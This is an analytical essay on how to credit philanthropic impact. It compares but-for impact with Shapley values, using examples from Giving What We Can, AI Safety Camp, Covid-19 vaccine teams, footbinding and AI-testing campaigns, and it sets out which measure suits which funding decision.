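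Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity. Whitfield (2025) estimated in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* that the organization caused about $6 of donations to highly effective charities for every dollar it spent. With pessimistic assumptions throughout, the figure fell to 90 cents.

If a donor would have given nothing without both Giving What We Can and GiveWell, Whitfield credits Giving What We Can with the whole donation. He says the aim is usefulness rather than "correct" attribution. GiveWell already exists, so Giving What We Can should have the full incentive to work with that donor. If Giving What We Can had no influence on a donor, he gives it no credit. Two pledgers who gave more than $1 million a year both reported no influence, so he excluded everyone who gave that much.

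This rule makes sense for staff deciding which donors to spend time on, but less so for someone who funds the whole network of organisations. If six organisations each spent the same amount and were all necessary for the same donations, each could report raising $6 for every dollar it spent, while the group as a whole only broke even.

Giving What We Can divides credit between winning a pledge and keeping the pledger giving. It estimates that an average 10% pledge leads to about $15,000 in donations that would not otherwise have reached highly effective charities. Whoever wins the pledge should count $10,000, and Giving What We Can counts the other $5,000 over the life of the pledge. Otherwise people could count the same money when someone signs and again when the donations arrive. Whitfield calls the split subjective and says the priority was to create the right incentives with easy-to-use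 numbers.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It has usually assumed that the person would otherwise have made the same change six months to four years later. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, tried asking campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change. Some gave answers such as 40%, but it was unclear what the percentage meant. Asking when the policy would have changed without them worked better, though this is still hard to answer.

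AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. It commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin examined 101 participants from three camps and found 21 who had published AI-related work after the camp but not before. After excluding those with earlier research experience, they were left with 8 who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

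A survey gave less certain results. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the figure is 4 out of 249 (1.6%). Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10%. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, and their middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000.

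They compare this with the $53,000 a year that one fund typically pays someone to build up their skills. But the same person could attend the camp, receive one of those grants and then take a job at a safety organisation, and all three funders could count that person as a new researcher. The assessment also had no comparison group, and it acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Even if the camp did produce the 8 researchers, they will not help much if the field is short of money rather than people.

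### Does maximising your own share maximise the total?

Sempere claims that if everyone puts their money where their own Shapley value per dollar is highest, the total value will be as large as possible. The claim holds in his main example, where two donors can either jointly fund a project that needs both of them and is worth 15, or fund separate projects worth 10 each. The table adds two other kinds of joint project, and in every case a donor who funds a separate project produces 10.

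| What the donors do | Project needs both, worth 15 | Project needs one, worth 30 | Project needs both, worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| One joins, the other goes alone | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Both go alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each donor has a but-for impact of 15 if both join the first project and 10 if both go alone. Donors who want the largest but-for impact will therefore prefer to join, even though the total is then 15 instead of 20. If only one then leaves, the other's money is wasted and the total falls to 10. With Shapley values, each donor gets 7.5 by joining and 10 by going alone, so both go alone and the total is 20.

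Sempere also imagines twenty people who can work together on a project worth 100 or separately on projects worth 10 each. If all twenty are indispensable to the joint project, each has a but-for impact of 100 but a Shapley value of 5. People who maximise their Shapley values will work separately and produce a total of 200.

The claim fails for the second project, which is worth 30 as soon as one person joins. Suppose one donor has joined and another is deciding whether to join. The second donor would add nothing by joining but get half the credit, a Shapley value of 15. Going alone gives a Shapley value of only 10. A donor who maximises their own Shapley value will therefore join, and the total will be 30 when 40 was possible. But-for reasoning gives the right answer, because it compares adding 0 by joining with adding 10 by going alone.

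The waste grows with more people. Suppose a project worth 100 needs only one of twenty people, and each could produce 10 elsewhere. Nine people can join and still get 11.1 each, so they have no reason to leave. If the other eleven work alone, the total is 210. It would have been 290 if only one person had joined and the other nineteen had worked alone.

Sempere's informal proof treats every dollar as a separate agent and assumes that the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get funded first. But identical dollars in the same project have equal Shapley values, so each dollar's value is the project's average return. To maximise total value, each dollar should go where it will add the most. When returns diminish, the average return is higher than what the next dollar would add, so funding by Shapley value gives popular projects too much money.

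Neither measure is enough for the third project, which needs both donors and is worth 30. If each expects the other to go alone, joining looks worthless by either measure, so both go alone and produce 20. The donors have to talk and agree to join.

It also matters whether the other person has already decided. Suppose one donor to the first project has paid and cannot get the money back. The second donor's Shapley value is still 7.5 for joining and 10 for going alone, but going alone now reduces the total from 15 to 10. A reader of Sempere's essay pointed this out and suggested treating commitments others have already made as part of the background. The second donor is then the only agent left, with a Shapley value of 15 for joining. This works only because a single agent's Shapley value equals their but-for impact.

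### When other funders are still deciding

David Manheim argues in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) that effective altruists are too quick to treat other people's decisions as fixed. One of his examples is the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer–BioNTech, Moderna and Oxford–AstraZeneca, which Western regulators approved at about the same time. In hindsight, each looks almost unnecessary because the other two would have been available anyway.

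Manheim supposes that each team had an independent 50% chance of success when it began. The chance that a particular team would be the only one to succeed was 12.5%. These chances sum to 37.5% across the three teams, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine was 87.5%. If a vaccine were worth three times what a team costs, each team would expect to recover only 37.5% of its cost, so nobody would fund any of them. Yet funding only one team would have had an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

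Commenters replied that 12.5% is the right figure only if the other two teams are certain to try. If the same calculation might deter those teams, each team's expected contribution is higher. Funders with the same goal could also decide together how many teams to support. One commenter supposed that a vaccine is worth 8 and a team costs 2.

| Teams | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value | Cost | Net benefit |
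|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One or two teams would be best. But if all three take part, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs, compared with 0 for doing nothing. So a team guided by its Shapley value will take part, even though the third team costs 2 and adds only 1.

Manheim's argument is more persuasive when funders deal with each other year after year. He criticises GiveWell for estimating how far its malaria grants would lead other large funders to spend less, then discounting its own impact by that amount. He thinks this treats potential partners as opponents and encourages each funder to leave the spending to others. Sempere makes a similar point with an example in which one of two donors waits for the other to pay, then claims the whole value of their joint project. If every donor does this, nobody will pay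 first.

Still, a funder cannot ignore displacement. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. The British government's aid department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on nets, but now spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's but-for impact is $750,000 worth of nets, and its Shapley value is $875,000. The $750,000 is the right figure for deciding whether to spend the million, because it measures how much better the result is than if the foundation had not acted.

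Organisations that look like substitutes may not replace each other in practice. Another commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia would not have freely accepted one another's vaccines, so each country had reason to make its own. Similarly, government offices in two countries might run the same AI tests, but each country's ministers might trust only their own office.

In the discussion, Manheim accepted that the Shapley value was the wrong tool for choosing grants. A commenter had pointed out that everyone's Shapley values sum to the total, so people who want to maximise the total can compare totals directly. The Shapley value would still be useful for assigning credit afterwards and judging track records. Manheim replied that telling funders to estimate but-for impact better amounts to telling them to get the right answer. He has a point, because the estimate depends on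 predicting how other funders will react.

### Why past returns can mislead

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise what they call "myopic marginalism", in which an evaluator divides a charity's past benefits by its past costs, or compares the latest increase in each, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as well. This is reasonable for bed nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last. It fails when benefits are lumpy, so that a small increase in effort can suddenly make a very large difference.

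In their simplest example, a farmer wants to clear rocks that each take two people to lift, so one worker alone can't lift any. If the farmer assumed the next worker would be as unproductive as the first, she would never hire anyone.

Social customs can work the same way. Côté and Steuwer describe how footbinding lasted for a thousand years in China, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Each family had reason to continue while most others did, so the first few to stop gained little. An evaluator who measured an anti-footbinding campaign's results just before the tipping point would have concluded that it was not working.

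AI testing could be lumpy too, if companies will delay their models only when enough rivals do the same. Suppose persuading them will take between 1 and 20 campaigns, with each number equally likely, and success is worth 100. The first campaign has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so its expected value is 5. After ten failures, the past return is still zero, but the eleventh campaign has a 1 in 10 chance of success and an expected value of 10.

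Failures should also make a funder more doubtful that the campaign can succeed at all. If there was originally a 50% chance that no number of campaigns would be enough, the chance that the next campaign succeeds starts at 1 in 40 and rises to only 1 in 30 after ten failures. Once the companies have agreed, another campaign is worth nothing, even though the past return looks excellent.

Côté and Steuwer think that evaluating lumpy projects requires the Shapley value, but that donors usually lack the information to calculate it. Donors would have to know what every possible group could achieve, including where the tipping point is. There may be few similar cases to learn from, as with footbinding, which only China practised. Côté and Steuwer allow exceptions, such as a water treatment plant, whose fixed costs engineers can estimate well.

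Côté and Steuwer are right about the missing information, but a funder does not need the Shapley value even when the information exists. To decide to hire both workers, the farmer only has to know that two can lift a rock and one cannot. The Shapley value might help her divide the pay. The figures for the testing campaigns are also but-for estimates, though they are forecasts and don't rely on past results. Côté and Steuwer could fairly reply that the range of 1 to 20 is a guess.

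Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators often cannot rank projects whose benefits come in large steps against projects whose benefits grow more smoothly, and that donors may reasonably support either. GiveWell prefers strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. Côté and Steuwer accept this preference but deny that every rational donor must share it. Donors can still rule out organisations that are badly run, secretive or poor at meeting their own goals.

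Returns can also change for more ordinary reasons. Giving What We Can's previous evaluation estimated $30 raised per dollar in 2020–2022, five times the later figure of $6. Part of the drop came from changes in method, but annual costs had also risen to about 2.5 times their earlier level while new pledges fell by about 40%. Whitfield warns that the later figure is also an average, not a forecast. AI Safety Camp grew from 32 participants to 130 over five camps, so the share who become researchers could differ from the share in the three camps that Holton and Yagudin studied.

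### From past shares to the next grant

In the testing example, the Shapley shares are 45 for ideas, 35 for people and 20 for institutions. But the score is already 100, the top of the scale, so spending more on any channel cannot raise it. The shares also don't measure the value of a second method or a larger office, because the outcome table only lists scores with and without each channel.

Suppose the funder wants to encourage testing in a second country, where the same outcome table applies. Companies there can already read the published method, so the score starts at 10. Bringing in researchers would add 60 points and opening an office would add 50. Paying for the method again would add nothing, even though ideas have the largest share of the credit for the past outcome.

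Costs can change the order again. If the researchers cost $6 million and the office $2 million, the researchers cost $100,000 per point and the office $40,000, so the office is the better first purchase. Once it opens, the researchers would add only 40 points, at $150,000 per point. Whether to hire them then depends on what else the money could fund.

Someone can think that ideas have contributed most to AI safety and also think that the field's bottleneck is now political will. If governments and companies have not yet used the good ideas they already have, those ideas may even be the reason that more would add little.

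### Choosing a measure for each purpose

| Purpose | Most useful quantity |
|---|---|
| Dividing a fixed prize for past work | Shares that sum to the whole, among those who actually contributed |
| Judging how capable an organisation is | What it did and how well, including its failures |
| Judging how well it chooses projects | The but-for impact it could reasonably have expected beforehand |
| Deciding on the next grant | The expected change in the total per dollar, allowing for how others will respond |
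| Coordinating several funders | The total from each possible joint plan |

Prize organisers cannot pay each contributor their but-for impact when those impacts sum to more than the prize fund. They can instead divide the fund by Shapley or Owen value, leaving out any backups that never acted, though small shares may do little to motivate future work.

Judging a track record by but-for impact in hindsight can be badly unfair. Leibniz was no less able a mathematician because Newton existed, so even an equal split of the credit is a poor measure of his ability. Someone deciding whether to hire him should look at his work. Whether he chose a good problem is a separate question that depends on what he could have known about Newton's progress. Similarly, all three vaccine teams may have made good decisions even if two would have been enough.

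Funders who are coordinating should first choose the plan with the highest total, then discuss credit. When the project worth 30 needs only one donor, the best plan is for one donor to fund it and the other to fund a smaller project alone, for a total of 40. Both donors may be reluctant to take the smaller project, but the Shapley value can help by splitting the credit equally. Either donor would have produced 30 without the other, and together they can produce 40, so each gets 20 whichever project they fund.

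This requires funders to agree on what the outcomes are worth. Suppose one funder cares mostly about catastrophic risks from AI and another about discrimination by AI systems. Each can fund either its favourite project, worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, or a separate testing project, worth 7 to each of them. If each acts alone, it will fund its favourite and get 10. If both fund testing, each gets 14, but either could get 17 by funding its favourite while the other funds testing. They therefore need an agreement that both can trust.
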